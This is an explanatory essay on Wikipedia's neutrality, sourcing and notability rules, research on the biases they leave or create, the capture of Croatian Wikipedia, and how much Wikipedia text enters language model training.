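# Wikipedia's rules and biases in language models, and what happens when models write the encyclopedia

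## What do Wikipedia's rules ask for, and how does a model learn from text written under them?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit in more than 300 languages. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, put its readership at over 15 billion article views a month. Several of these researchers work at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site. Companies also use Wikipedia's text to train nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The volunteers write under rules they made themselves about how to describe a dispute, what counts as a source and which subjects get an article. A model trained on Wikipedia learns from millions of pages that share a house style and a particular idea of fairness, along with whatever slants and gaps the rules leave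 in place. Models now write encyclopedia text too, so some of what they learned from Wikipedia may end up in the training data of later models.

### The rules

English Wikipedia has three core content policies, and the best known is the neutral point of view, or NPOV. Articles must describe the significant views that reliable sources have published on a subject, fairly and in proportion, without taking a side. In *NeutralPointOfView*, a page from 2001, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales advised contributors to write about "what people believe" rather than "what is so". He wrote that he thought laissez-faire capitalism was the best social system, but that an article should not argue for it. It should give the arguments of its advocates and of the people who disagree. What people believe is a matter of fact, so writers who disagree about capitalism can still agree on how to describe their disagreement.

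The current policy gives each view space "in proportion" to its prominence in reliable sources, whatever its popularity among editors or the general public. Wikipedians call this principle due weight. The article on the Earth, for example, leaves out modern flat-Earth belief, which has its own article. Larry Sanger, the other founder and now a critic of the site, contrasts this with his own draft of January 2002, which told editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" and never to imply that one side is correct. Sanger's wording required editors to know what the sides are, but the current policy also requires them to judge how much reliable published work supports each one, and that depends on which publications count as reliable.

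Johnson and colleagues explain that editors following NPOV try to describe a controversy without settling it or looking for a middle position, and that if the reliable sources on a subject are mostly damning, a faithful summary will be damning too. The sources themselves don't have to be neutral. A government's website may be thoroughly biased and still be the best place to learn that government's official position.

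Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check a claim against a published reliable source. Whoever adds a statement has to show that it meets this requirement. Quotations need an inline citation, and so does anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. Editors must leave out a true fact that nobody has published, and they may also agree to leave out a verifiable detail that doesn't improve the article.

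Wikipedia's no original research policy also stops editors from building their own arguments out of well-sourced parts. If one source supports A and another supports B, an editor may not combine them to suggest C unless a published source draws that conclusion. The policy's own example concerns the United Nations, which exists to keep the peace, and the 160 wars since its creation. Joining the two facts with "but" implies that the UN has failed, while joining them with "and" and writing "only 160 wars" implies that it has done rather well. Either sentence would need a published source that makes the same argument. According to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper run by Wikipedia's volunteers, these rules lead editors to argue less about what is true and more about which sources to use and how.

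Since 2018, English Wikipedia's editors have kept a "perennial sources" list that records their conclusions about outlets they have repeatedly argued over. Its grades run from "generally reliable" through "marginally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated" to "blacklisted". The *Daily Mail*, in 2017, was the first newspaper they deprecated. Many of the ratings are narrow. Johnson and colleagues note that editors consider CNET generally reliable only before October 2020, and HuffPost generally reliable except on politics. They also cite research that found only 23% of English articles used any source on the list, so most articles rely on publications that the list does not grade.

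A separate test, notability, decides whether a subject gets its own article. Wikipedia's notability guideline presumes that it should if independent, reliable sources have covered it in some depth. Fame and importance are beside the point, except that they tend to bring coverage. The guideline calls Wikipedia a "lagging indicator": the outside world has to take notice first. It has no bearing on what goes inside an article, where due weight governs. (It is easy to see how gaps in the press could become gaps in the encyclopedia, and there is a good deal of research on which ones do.)

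### How volunteers enforce them

Most edits go live at once and are checked afterwards. The basic tool is the revert, which restores an earlier version of the page. *HelloFresh* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on real editorial decisions, counted around 7 million edits in January 2024, of which editors reverted 300,000, or about 4%. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) traced 12,666 newcomers' edits that were undone within 48 hours. In 1,375 cases, the newcomers undid the edits themselves, usually within minutes. When another editor did it, the median delay was 105 minutes, but the true median is higher because the 48-hour cutoff excludes slower reverts. Reverts began as a defence against vandals, but *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) points out that experienced editors also use them on each other.

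A gentler option for an editor who doubts a statement is to tag it "citation needed", which gives others time to find a source. Every article also has a talk page where editors can discuss its content, and if they can't agree, they can open a request for comment to invite the wider community. On the most contentious subjects, editors restrict who may take part. The Wikipedians interviewed for *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) described articles on the Russia-Ukraine war that only people with more than 500 edits and 30 days on the site could change. Everyone else had to request changes on the talk page, where editors closed or collapsed threads that broke the rules. The last resort for a whole article is a deletion discussion, which can also end with the article being merged into a broader one.

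### One sentence, rewritten

A real case shows how the rules work together. On January 20, 2025, at a rally after Donald Trump's inauguration, Elon Musk made a straight-arm gesture that some observers took for a Nazi salute and others for an awkward wave. That afternoon an editor added "Musk appeared to perform a Nazi salute" to his Wikipedia biography, citing *The Jerusalem Post*. Another editor deleted it two minutes later. The journalist Josh Dzieza, in NPR's *Recent attacks on Wikipedia may have more to do with politics* (2025), said it then took about 7,000 words of debate over several days to settle a couple of sentences. An editor applying the policies one at a time could turn the original sentence into something like the eventual version as follows.

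1. Take the sentence out. It is damaging, it concerns a living person, and it rests on one same-day news report. Under the verifiability policy, editors remove poorly sourced contentious material about living people immediately, and whoever wants it back has to find better support.
2. Put it back with several strong sources and a named judge: "Several newspapers reported that Musk appeared to perform a Nazi salute." The original left open to whom it "appeared", so the encyclopedia itself seemed to be making the call. NPOV requires attribution for a contested reading.
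3. Separate what anyone can see on the video from what people made of it: "Musk twice extended his right arm towards the crowd. Several newspapers compared the gesture to a Nazi salute." This is NPOV again. Undisputed facts go in plainly, with no "according to".
4. Cut whatever the editors worked out for themselves. People on the talk page argued from the angle of Musk's palm. Unless a reliable source makes that argument about this gesture, it is original research, however convincing.
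5. Add Musk's reply, since due weight covers the subject's own widely reported answer: "Musk denied any meaning behind the gesture." An earlier draft might have had "claimed", a verb that editors avoid under NPOV because it hints that the speaker is lying.
6. Keep it in proportion to the rest of his life, which at that point filled about 8,600 words. This is due weight as well.

Shroff (2025), writing in *The Atlantic*, quoted the wording that stood on the page for a time: "The gesture was compared to a Nazi salute or fascist salute." This comes close to what the NPOV policy asks for, but it doesn't name anybody who made the comparison, and the policy discourages vague attribution. According to The Signpost (2025), the request for comment ended in favour of a limited mention, yet by February the biography had a long paragraph on the affair. Somebody had also given the gesture its own article,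 which survived a deletion discussion.

### What a model learns from the result

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with arbitrary values. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of adjusting them. Developers assemble an enormous body of text, with Wikipedia as one part of it, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program compares this forecast with the token that does come. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. Suppose the text reads "compared the gesture to a Nazi" and the next word is "salute". If the model gave "salute" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave 0.05, the penalty is about 3. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the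 direction that would have lowered the penalty, and does so again across trillions of tokens. (Perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is *e* raised to the average penalty, so lower is better.)

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If it is given the start of an encyclopedia article or a forum argument, it writes more of the same. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, on comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two answers, and on rewards, for instance for solving a problem correctly.

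Pretraining penalizes a model's prediction errors in the same way whether a token reflects a fact or a writing habit. For example, an article about a dam might say, "Critics argued that the dam, completed in 1962, displaced 4,000 villagers." Having stored the date helps the model predict "1962". Having learned that articles about dams often mention the people who lived in the valley helps it predict "displaced", and having learned how encyclopedias treat critics helps it predict "argued" rather than "proved". Training pushes the model to learn all of these at once, without anyone having to write rules for them.

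What the model learns is tied to context, so a base model that sounds like Wikipedia after a Wikipedia-like opening has shown only that it can imitate the encyclopedia. Whether the finished assistant does the same by default, when a user asks a casual question, depends heavily on post-training. An article also contains the outcome of the editing but very little of the work. The deleted sentence about Musk no longer appears in it, and the 7,000 words are on a different page. An editor can write "critics argued" after reading six critics or after making them up, and the model's penalty for mispredicting those words is the same in both cases.

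### Salience, stance and manner

A model could learn at least three things from Wikipedia besides facts. Salience is how readily it brings up a subject or connects it with another. Stance is the position it takes for or against something. Manner is how it states things, including whether it attributes claims, hedges them or cites sources. If a user asks for a short biography of Musk, salience is whether the answer mentions the gesture, stance is whether it treats the gesture as a Nazi salute, and manner is whether it attributes that judgment to anyone. Wikipedia's notability rule should mostly affect salience, since it determines which subjects have articles. The rules on wording shape manner, and due weight probably affects both salience and stance.

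How often a model mentions a subject does not by itself reveal which side the model favours. The same is true of Wikipedia's editors. Many who edit political articles specialise in one party, but Johnson and colleagues cite studies that also had the editors' stated ideology, and the correlation was weak. Someone who mostly edits articles about Republicans may support the party, oppose it or just be interested in the subject. Nor does a firm opinion show that a model often raises a subject, since it can give one when asked about something it would never have raised.

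Manner is an even poorer guide to stance. The two sentences about the UN and its 160 wars are equally dry and rest on the same facts, but they imply opposite views. Yet most quantitative work on Wikipedia's neutrality looks only at tone, Johnson and colleagues note, because a program can assess tone from the article alone, whereas due weight depends partly on what the article leaves out. Some popular tools misjudge even tone. Sentiment analysis, for example, may score a plainly worded sentence about somebody's death as negative. A test showing that a chatbot sounds even-handed likewise doesn't establish its stance. We also can't tell from it where the chatbot learned that tone, since post-training can teach it too.

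All three could also pass from Wikipedia to models and back. Editors read published sources and write articles under the rules. Developers train a model on those articles, along with much else. People then use the model to write news stories, web pages and reports, and some use it to draft encyclopedia text, which Wikipedia restricts. Editors cite some of the published material and keep some of the drafts, so the encyclopedia changes a little. Developers then collect a new copy for the next model, completing one training generation. In a shorter version of this cycle, a model writes the whole encyclopedia without volunteers.

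## Which biases do the rules leave in place, and which do they create?

Some of Wikipedia's biases come from who edits it. Others would persist even if the editors were perfectly representative of humanity, because the rules make every editor rely on the same published sources. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in a finished article, and a model trained on the article learns both.

### Who edits, and whom they write about

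The Wikimedia Foundation surveyed editors in March and April 2024, according to its *Community Insights* page. Worldwide, 80% of editors identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say (people could choose more than one answer), according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). In the United States, the share of women has stayed around 16–18%. Among American editors, 3% were Black and 3.2% Hispanic, compared with 14.2% and 19.5% of the population.

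These numbers depend on who answers a survey. In April 2024 The Signpost found somewhat more balanced gender ratios in a different survey of readers and contributors. Those answers were not weighted to correct for who had responded. The exact share of men is uncertain, but there is little doubt that they are a large majority.

The subjects of Wikipedia's biographies are mostly men too. When volunteers founded the Women in Red project in 2015 to write missing biographies of women, about 15.5% of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women. Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone* puts the count in December 2024 at 408,183 out of 2,040,570, or just over 20%. By 20 June 2026, according to Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, the share was 20.38% of 2,135,812. If the two counts are comparable, women made up about 28% of the biographies that editors added in those 18 months, but the overall share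 rose only slightly because there were already two million biographies.

Nobody can say what the right percentage of women would be. An encyclopedia covers centuries in which most governments, armies and universities excluded women, so 50% is a strange target for the whole collection. Comparisons within a single present-day profession, some of which appear below, are more informative.

Wikipedia has a similar geographic tilt. In a 2025 study, Guillaume Rollin and José Lages used the links between articles to rank 237 philosophers in nine language editions, including Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The rankings varied a good deal between editions, but Bayer and Czarking0 (2026) note in *Women in blue?* that Western philosophers were disproportionately common among the most influential. The sources lean the same way. An analysis of a 2008 copy of Wikipedia found that it cited the BBC far more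 than any other news outlet, and that most of the top 20 outlets were American, with four British and four Australian. That count is old and may no longer hold in detail.

Different language editions can also give different accounts of the same event. In 1995 the Bosnian Serb army killed thousands of Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica, a town that Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect. The media scholar Richard Rogers compared Wikipedia's articles on Srebrenica across languages. The Dutch article concentrated on the "fall" of the town and the English one on the "massacre" that followed, while the Croatian and Bosnian ones described genocide. An early Serbian version played down the killings, and editors then began fighting over it.

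Such differences come partly from policy. Johnson and colleagues counted 126 editions with a formal NPOV policy in 2025, out of more than 300, and each community interprets and enforces its own version. The differences also arise partly because editors in some languages have very few open-access journals and newspapers to cite, while others have plenty. Small editions can fill space with machine translation, but this causes other problems.

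### How a rule makes a gap

In the 1980s the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland and her doctoral supervisor, Gérard Mourou, developed chirped pulse amplification, a technique for making very short, very intense laser pulses. By the spring of 2018 she was a professor at the University of Waterloo and a former president of the Optical Society. That spring somebody submitted a draft article about her to English Wikipedia, and in May a volunteer reviewer turned it down because its references did not show that she qualified for an article.

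A reviewer applying the general notability test could not have counted Strickland's papers, which were reliable but not independent of her, since she had written them. Her university's page about her wasn't independent either, and the Optical Society's pages were doubtful because she had run the society. Profiles in newspapers or magazines would have been enough, but journalists had shown almost no interest in her. On October 2, she and Mourou, who already had an article, won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Her contribution to laser physics hadn't changed since May, but newspapers around the world now profiled her, and editors had an article about her up the same day.

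English Wikipedia has a separate guideline for academics, under which leading a major scholarly society can be enough to qualify without any press coverage, so a different reviewer might have accepted the draft. An editor could also have mentioned her in the article on the laser technique, since a mention doesn't require notability. But unlike her, most people whom the press overlooks have never led such a society, and they can qualify only under the general test.

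Verifiability has a harsher effect on knowledge that nobody has written down. If a community passes on its history, law or medicine by word of mouth, an editor who learned it growing up has nothing to cite. Recording an elder and quoting the recording would usually count as original research. Yang and Colavizza (2024), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, warn that the sourcing rules may in this way keep "broad and important areas of knowledge" out of the encyclopedia.

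The due weight policy then applies the same filter inside each article. Suppose twenty newspaper stories and engineering reports describe the electricity from a new dam, and one describes the villagers it displaced. Even a fair editor who follows the policy carefully will write several paragraphs about the electricity and a sentence or two about the villagers, and may regret the result. If no reporter had covered the villagers, the article would not mention them.

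Johnson and colleagues call the reporters' part of this gatekeeping bias, and they advise researchers to separate it from any bias in how Wikipedians choose among existing sources. Retraining editors won't help much if the press is at fault, but if editors are passing over good sources, someone can add them. Johnson and colleagues also point out that fair articles can add up to an unfair encyclopedia, for instance if editors write separate articles about one party's scandals and not the other's. In American politics, research has traced most of the slant across whole topics to missing articles, and less of it to the wording of existing ones.

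Bayer and Czarking0 review two studies of professors which suggest that Wikipedia doesn't just pass on the world's neglect. In the first, a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, neither the number of published papers nor the number of awards predicted who had an article in German Wikipedia. Press coverage did, but only weakly. The odds ratio was 1.005, so if the unit is a single press article, about a hundred would raise the odds by 65%. Professors who networked more or were more active on social media also had better odds, and those at universities of applied sciences had far lower odds. These are only correlations, and German Wikipedia sets its own notability criteria, but the results suggest that being known to someone who might write the article matters as well as press coverage.

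The other study covered 2,104 female and 3,721 male biology professors at leading American research universities. Until 2018 the women were significantly less likely than the men to have a biography. By 2022 this had reversed, and in 2024 the women were 25% more likely to have one. Editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. Earlier analyses of sociology, economics and physics had found men about twice as likely as women to have a biography, according to PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*.

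Press coverage of women biologists is unlikely to have changed enough in those years to explain this. Many of the women must have been eligible already, or else editors began applying a lower bar to them, and there is some evidence for the second reading: the women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men with them, and shorter careers. On either reading, a few hundred hours of volunteers' attention closed a gap that one might have blamed on the rules. (Deletion is a further place where editors' choices matter. Fortune's *Women's Wikipedia pages are more likely than men's to be nominated* (2021) covered research by Francesca Tripodi on that pattern, but Johnson and colleagues describe the later evidence on deletion as mixed.)

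### Do the articles lean left?

The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu made the first large measurement of political bias in Wikipedia. As Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) explains, they borrowed a method that other economists had designed for newspapers. It uses 1,000 phrases that one party's members of Congress used much more than the other's in 2005. For example, Democrats tended to say "estate tax" where Republicans said "death tax". Greenstein and Zhu found 111,216 Wikipedia articles containing the word "democrat" or "republican", removed those about other countries' politics, and counted the phrases in the roughly 70,000 left.

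Articles started in 2002 had a strong Democratic slant in their first versions. Later ones had less, and after 2005 the year of creation made little difference. The average slant moved toward the middle over the decade, mainly because newer articles came to outnumber older ones, and only slightly because editors revised existing articles.

An obvious weakness of the method is that 60% of the articles on American politics contained none of the phrases. Greenstein acknowledged that these articles might be neutral or that the test might be uninformative about them, though he thought follow-up work favoured neutrality. Counting phrases also can't distinguish partisanship from formality. "Estate tax" is the name in the tax code, so an encyclopedia that uses official names will look a little Democratic on that item.

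Later research suggests that revision does more to reduce bias. Johnson and colleagues cite work in which articles became more moderate in tone as they accumulated edits. In that work, slanted articles attracted editors with opposing views, the most biased contributors dropped out, and others became more moderate. A related study combined editing records with a survey of editors' politics and found that groups with mixed views produced better articles than like-minded ones. Only 118 of the 500 editors contacted answered the survey.

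*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, gives a more recent measurement. To avoid picking terms by hand, Rozado took 1,628 politically loaded terms from existing lists, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and institutions. He drew up to 200 paragraphs containing each term from an October 2022 copy of English Wikipedia and had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo label each paragraph's use of the term as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Including 24 test terms, this came to 175,205 labels, or about 106 per term.

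On average, the paragraphs mentioned right-of-centre names more negatively than left-of-centre ones. Rozado calls the tendency "mild to moderate". He found it for recent US presidents, Supreme Court justices, senators, House members and governors, for prime ministers of Western countries since 2000, and for American journalists and news organisations. Anger and disgust were more common around right-leaning names, and joy was more common around left-leaning ones.

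Rozado found no real difference between left and right for American think tanks or British members of Parliament. The result for MPs was borderline significant, but the effect was negligible. He suggests that British politics may be less polarised, and that namesakes who aren't politicians may have distorted the data. If English Wikipedia's editors simply wrote more harshly about the right, one would expect Conservative MPs to be affected too. Something particular to American politics, or to a limited number of much-discussed people, explains the pattern at least as well as the general slant that some critics of the site see in it.

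The biggest problem, a common one in sentiment analysis, is that plainly reported bad news can count as negative. Rozado considered a related objection, that conservatives might express more negative emotion and Wikipedia merely reports it. He replied that other studies dispute whether conservatives do, and that he had told the model to rate how the text treated the person, regardless of what the person said. This instruction deals with angry quotations but does much less about scandals, lost court cases and hostile press coverage, which NPOV requires editors to report in proportion to the sources.

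The choice of judge matters as well. Rozado's model passed a basic check, rating Nelson Mandela positively and Joseph Goebbels negatively, but that is a long way from showing that it treats a Republican and a Democratic senator alike. Johnson and colleagues urge caution with such judges, partly because commercial models have nearly all trained on Wikipedia. They would confine sentiment analysis to closely matched samples, and their example is to compare an article's language with that of the sources it cites. For Rozado's senators, this would mean scoring the cited news stories too. If the articles were harsher than the stories, the editors would have some explaining to do. If they were equally harsh, the difference would have come in with the sources, or with the senators. Rozado himself describes his evidence as suggestive. (He also compared Wikipedia with OpenAI's models, which is a separate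 question.)

Yang and Colavizza used a dataset of 29.3 million citations from English Wikipedia in May 2020 and scored the news outlets by the politics of their Facebook followers. Each follower counts from −2 for very liberal to +2 for very conservative, and the outlet's score is the average. The average citation scored −0.51. An outlet would get about the same score if its audience were 20% very liberal, 35% liberal, 25% moderate, 15% conservative and 5% very conservative.

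The lean appeared in every broad subject, though it was weaker for sports and stronger for politics and India. To test whether editors were accepting some slant to get reliable sources, Yang and Colavizza added ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades outlets on accuracy. They found no clear relationship between reliability and slant. Compared with "mostly factual" outlets, those rated "high" leaned slightly more liberal and those rated "very high" slightly more conservative, while "mixed" outlets were the most liberal. *The Guardian*, which the site rated as mixed, supplied more than half the citations in the very liberal group. An apparent link between low reliability and conservative outlets disappeared when they left out YouTube.

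Yang and Colavizza could attach a political score to only 4.9 million of the nearly 30 million citations, or 16.6%. The scores describe each outlet's audience, and a liberal readership doesn't make a football report or an obituary liberal. They did not examine how editors used each source. Comparing −0.51 with zero is only right if all usable news coverage averages zero. If the outlets that do most of the original reporting have mainly liberal readers, an editor choosing among them at random would end up well to the left of zero. Yang and Colavizza list the accessibility of liberal outlets among the possible causes, along with the editors' own leanings and flaws in the measurement.

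A moderate lean in the news sources therefore seems fairly well established, at least for 2020, and the more negative sentiment around prominent American conservatives is probably real too. Their cause is still unclear. The due-weight rule would carry a lean in the reliable press into the articles even if no editor cared about politics, and none of the three studies had a baseline that could separate this effect from editors' preferences.

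### Does enforcement work?

Editors who think an article breaks the neutrality rule can put a banner at the top saying that its neutrality is disputed. Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018), in *Mind Your POV*, tested whether these banners help. They collected the 7,464 articles that carried one in early 2013, along with 2.7 million past versions, and found when each article was first tagged. For the main analysis, they kept the roughly 1,700 articles with at least 40 later revisions, leaving out those where the tagger went on to do the editing.

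To measure bias they counted words from ten lists. One was Wikipedia's own "words to watch", such as "fortunately" and "notable". Others covered hedges, positive and negative words, and strongly subjective ones. In one correction from their data, an editor changed "dictated" to "overseen". They then fitted this equation to the 40 revisions before the tag and the 40 after it:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃*TX*

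*Y* is the share of an article's words that come from a given list, *T* is time, and *X* is 0 before the tag and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the tag, and β₃ is how much the trend changed after it. Subtracting the earlier trend matters because articles might have been improving anyway.

The trend turned significantly downward for nine of the ten lists. After 40 revisions, the drop ranged from 1.9% for reporting verbs such as "claim" to 8.7% for strongly subjective words. "Words to watch" fell by 5.4%, so an article with 100 of them would have had about 95 at the same length. The effect held when Pavalanathan and colleagues excluded disputes that had lasted more than three years.

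Editors hardly changed how they wrote after their passages were corrected. Their later edits contained slightly fewer words from four of the lists, but their use of words from the other six, including "words to watch", did not change significantly. A conversation on a talk page made almost no difference either. Experienced editors already used less of this language, which may mean that they slowly learned to avoid it or that people who use less of it stay longer.

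So the articles improved because other people fixed them. This helps models slightly, since developers train on the articles, whether or not the first author's writing has improved. But the improvement is modest. The tags weren't randomly assigned, and editors presumably tag articles when they are at their worst, so some might have recovered without a banner. More importantly, a word list measures only tone, so the study doesn't show whether the tagged articles came closer to giving each view due weight.

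Editors may enforce the sourcing rules more effectively. Johnson and colleagues report that the number of English Wikipedia sentences without a citation has fallen steadily over the past ten years. Once editors judge a source unreliable, the median time it stays in articles falls to a third.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

The rules work only if enough independent people enforce them. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators (volunteers with extra powers, such as blocking other users) controlled Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right accounts of history. When other editors objected, the group reverted their edits and banned them.

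The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, one of the largest concentration camps in Europe during the Second World War. The camp was run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian article also gave the much lower victim counts of known deniers as much space as the estimates of professional historians. Giving them equal space plainly breached due weight, but it looked balanced, and a program that checked the article for loaded words could easily have passed it.

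Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, asked why this happened to the Croatian edition and apparently not to the Serbian one, which had a similar history and faced similar pressures. In 2022 they interviewed 15 people, mostly editors and administrators of the two and volunteers who work across many editions. Their answer has three parts.

Both editions were worth capturing because each was read on about 4 million devices a month and nationalist stories resonated with their communities. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions had much smaller audiences. The Serbo-Croatian edition serves speakers of all the national variants, and one editor described it as a place for "outcasts".

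The editions differed in how freely they gave out power early on. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled promoting anyone who edited for a month to administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months to "bureaucrat", a role that can appoint and remove administrators. On Croatian Wikipedia, the founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and the leader of the next group was for a while practically the only active bureaucrat. Newcomers could be promoted only if they got on with that group.

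The Croatian group also preferred personal ties to formal procedures. Its members agreed on their positions in private Discord and Telegram chats, then presented them to others as settled. According to one interviewee, a leading administrator installed friends as "checkusers", who investigate abuse using the technical data behind accounts, and one of these friends later fabricated evidence.

Fifteen interviews about two editions can't show how much each factor mattered, and people who lived through a fight like this will remember it in their own way. But the account is consistent with the number of editors available to check content. Croatian Wikipedia has averaged 181 active editors a month since 2016, compared with 318 for the Serbian edition. English Wikipedia has far more, and one interviewee thought its established structures would be very hard for such a group to take over. Another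 pointed out that few people watch its less visible articles.

Volunteers from the wider community had many of the administrators removed by 2020, and in 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment that called the affair "project capture". Wikipedia saves earlier versions of its articles, so editors could repair them, but a copy downloaded in 2018 to train a model would still contain the labour camp description.

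## How much of a model's training comes from Wikipedia?

Wikipedia made up 3% of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and 0.04% of the main training mix for Olmo 3, a late-2025 model whose developers documented its data in detail. Both figures count only Wikipedia's own articles, but the encyclopedia also reaches models indirectly. Developers have used it to decide which web pages to keep, other sites copy it, language models rewrite web pages in its style for use as training data, and chatbots look things up in it. The direct share is easy to calculate when developers disclose their data, but it is a poor guide to Wikipedia's total influence.

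### The direct share

GPT-3's developers trained it on five sources, but not in proportion to their size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, explains that they repeated the text they considered better and accepted a little overfitting in exchange. (A model overfits when it memorises its training text at the expense of more general patterns.) Over 300 billion tokens of training, GPT-3 went through a 3-billion-token copy of English Wikipedia 3.4 times, but through less than half of a filtered web crawl of 410 billion tokens. Wikipedia therefore made up about 3% of the training text, compared with the 0.6% or so it would have been in proportion to size.

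Repeating a source raises its share by less than one might expect. To get the effective share, multiply the source's size by the number of passes, then divide by the total of the same products for all the sources. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an English dataset built from 22 sources, has all the numbers:

1. One copy of English Wikipedia takes up 6.38 GiB of the 825.18 GiB in the collection, or 0.77%.
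2. A model trained on the whole dataset goes through Wikipedia three times, so Wikipedia contributes 19.1 GiB.
3. The model also goes through some other sources more than once, which brings the total to 1,254.2 GiB.
4. Wikipedia's effective share is 19.1 divided by 1,254.2, or 1.53%.

Three passes only doubled Wikipedia's share, and in a modern training run the share stays tiny even after several passes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an open model that NVIDIA trained on 20 trillion tokens. A cleaned copy of English Wikipedia has about 3.7 billion tokens, so five passes would make up 0.09% of that run. Matching GPT-3's 3% would take about 160 passes, but according to research cited in *Olmo 3* (2025), the benefit of repeating a document falls off rapidly after a handful.

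*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger share for Meta's first LLaMA models, 4.5%, or about 63 billion of their 1.4 trillion training tokens. The Wikipedia text came from 20 language editions, including a copy of the Croatian edition from the summer of 2022. By then many of the administrators who had taken control of that edition were gone, though some of their text may have remained.

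The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab, uses much less Wikipedia in its Olmo models. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks made up 0.1% of the training mix in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), or 3.7 billion of about 3.9 trillion tokens. For Olmo 3, the lab had the same amount available but used two-thirds of it, in a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. By contrast, it used a collection of maths web pages about four and a half times and a collection of computer code three times.

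The lab chose these proportions by training many small models on different mixes and predicting which mix would do best on a set of benchmarks. The benchmarks cover subjects such as science, medicine, maths, code and general knowledge, but none tests neutrality or sourcing, so more Wikipedia might have changed Olmo 3 in ways that nobody was measuring. *Dolma* (2024), from an earlier project at the same lab, provides a little evidence on the effect of adding Wikipedia. It compared one-billion-parameter models trained on several mixes and found that they predicted web text about equally well, while those with extra academic papers and Wikipedia were better at predicting academic papers. The experimenters raised both sources together, so the improvement may have had little to do with Wikipedia.

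*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) says that developers weight Wikipedia more heavily than web text, which is true of GPT-3 and LLaMA. But Olmo 3's developers repeated the web pages they rated highest up to seven times, and trained the model on less than one full pass through Wikipedia.

### A larger share near the end

Wikipedia can make up a larger share of the text late in training than it does overall. Many developers begin with broad web text and save what they consider their best text for the last stage, when training adjusts the parameters by smaller and smaller amounts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describe two smaller NVIDIA models, both give Wikipedia as their example of the high-quality text that dominates this stage.

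*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives exact figures for Comma, a model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Material from Wikimedia's sites made up 15.3% of the last 37.7 billion tokens of training. The developers used less than half of the Wikimedia text they had and repeated none of it, but its share was large because the rest of the mix was small too.

Olmo 3 also had a late training stage of 100 billion tokens, of which 3 billion (3%) were reading-comprehension material that another language model had generated from Wikipedia passages. This was slightly more text than Wikipedia had contributed to the entire main mix.

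Wikipedia can make up a much larger share of a research model's data throughout training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports training models of up to 2.5 billion parameters on a mix that was 6.0% Wikipedia. A further 7.4% came from a source labelled "Wikiref", which appears to consist of pages that Wikipedia cites. Experiments on such models could easily overstate Wikipedia's effect on a large commercial model.

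| Source | Wikipedia text available | Passes | Share of that training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | 3 billion tokens | 3.4 | 3% |
| *The Pile* | 6.38 GiB | 3 | 1.53% |
| Touvron and colleagues | 83 GB, 20 languages | 2.45 | 4.5% |
| *The Common Pile v0.1*, last stage | 57.4 GB, all Wikimedia sites | 0.4 | 15.3% |
| *Olmo 3*, main stage | 3.69 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | 0.7 | 0.04% |
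| *Olmo 3*, late stage | 4.22 billion tokens of generated questions | 0.7 | 3% |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't disclose how much of their leading models' training data comes from Wikipedia. Companies that release a model's parameters often disclose little more about its data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, summarises the mix as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, which doesn't show Wikipedia's share. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, complain that most releases document their training with little more than a total token count. They give amounts for individual datasets for their own model, Soofi S. In their summary, academic and wiki text together make up 8.0% of the first training stage and 6.4% of the second.

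People still repeat the claim that Wikipedia makes up 3–5% of ChatGPT's training data. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025), for instance, takes the figure from a 2023 article. The range fits the published numbers for GPT-3 and LLaMA, but OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT many times since. If OpenAI's current training mixes resemble those of recent open models, Wikipedia's articles are probably well under 1% of the total.

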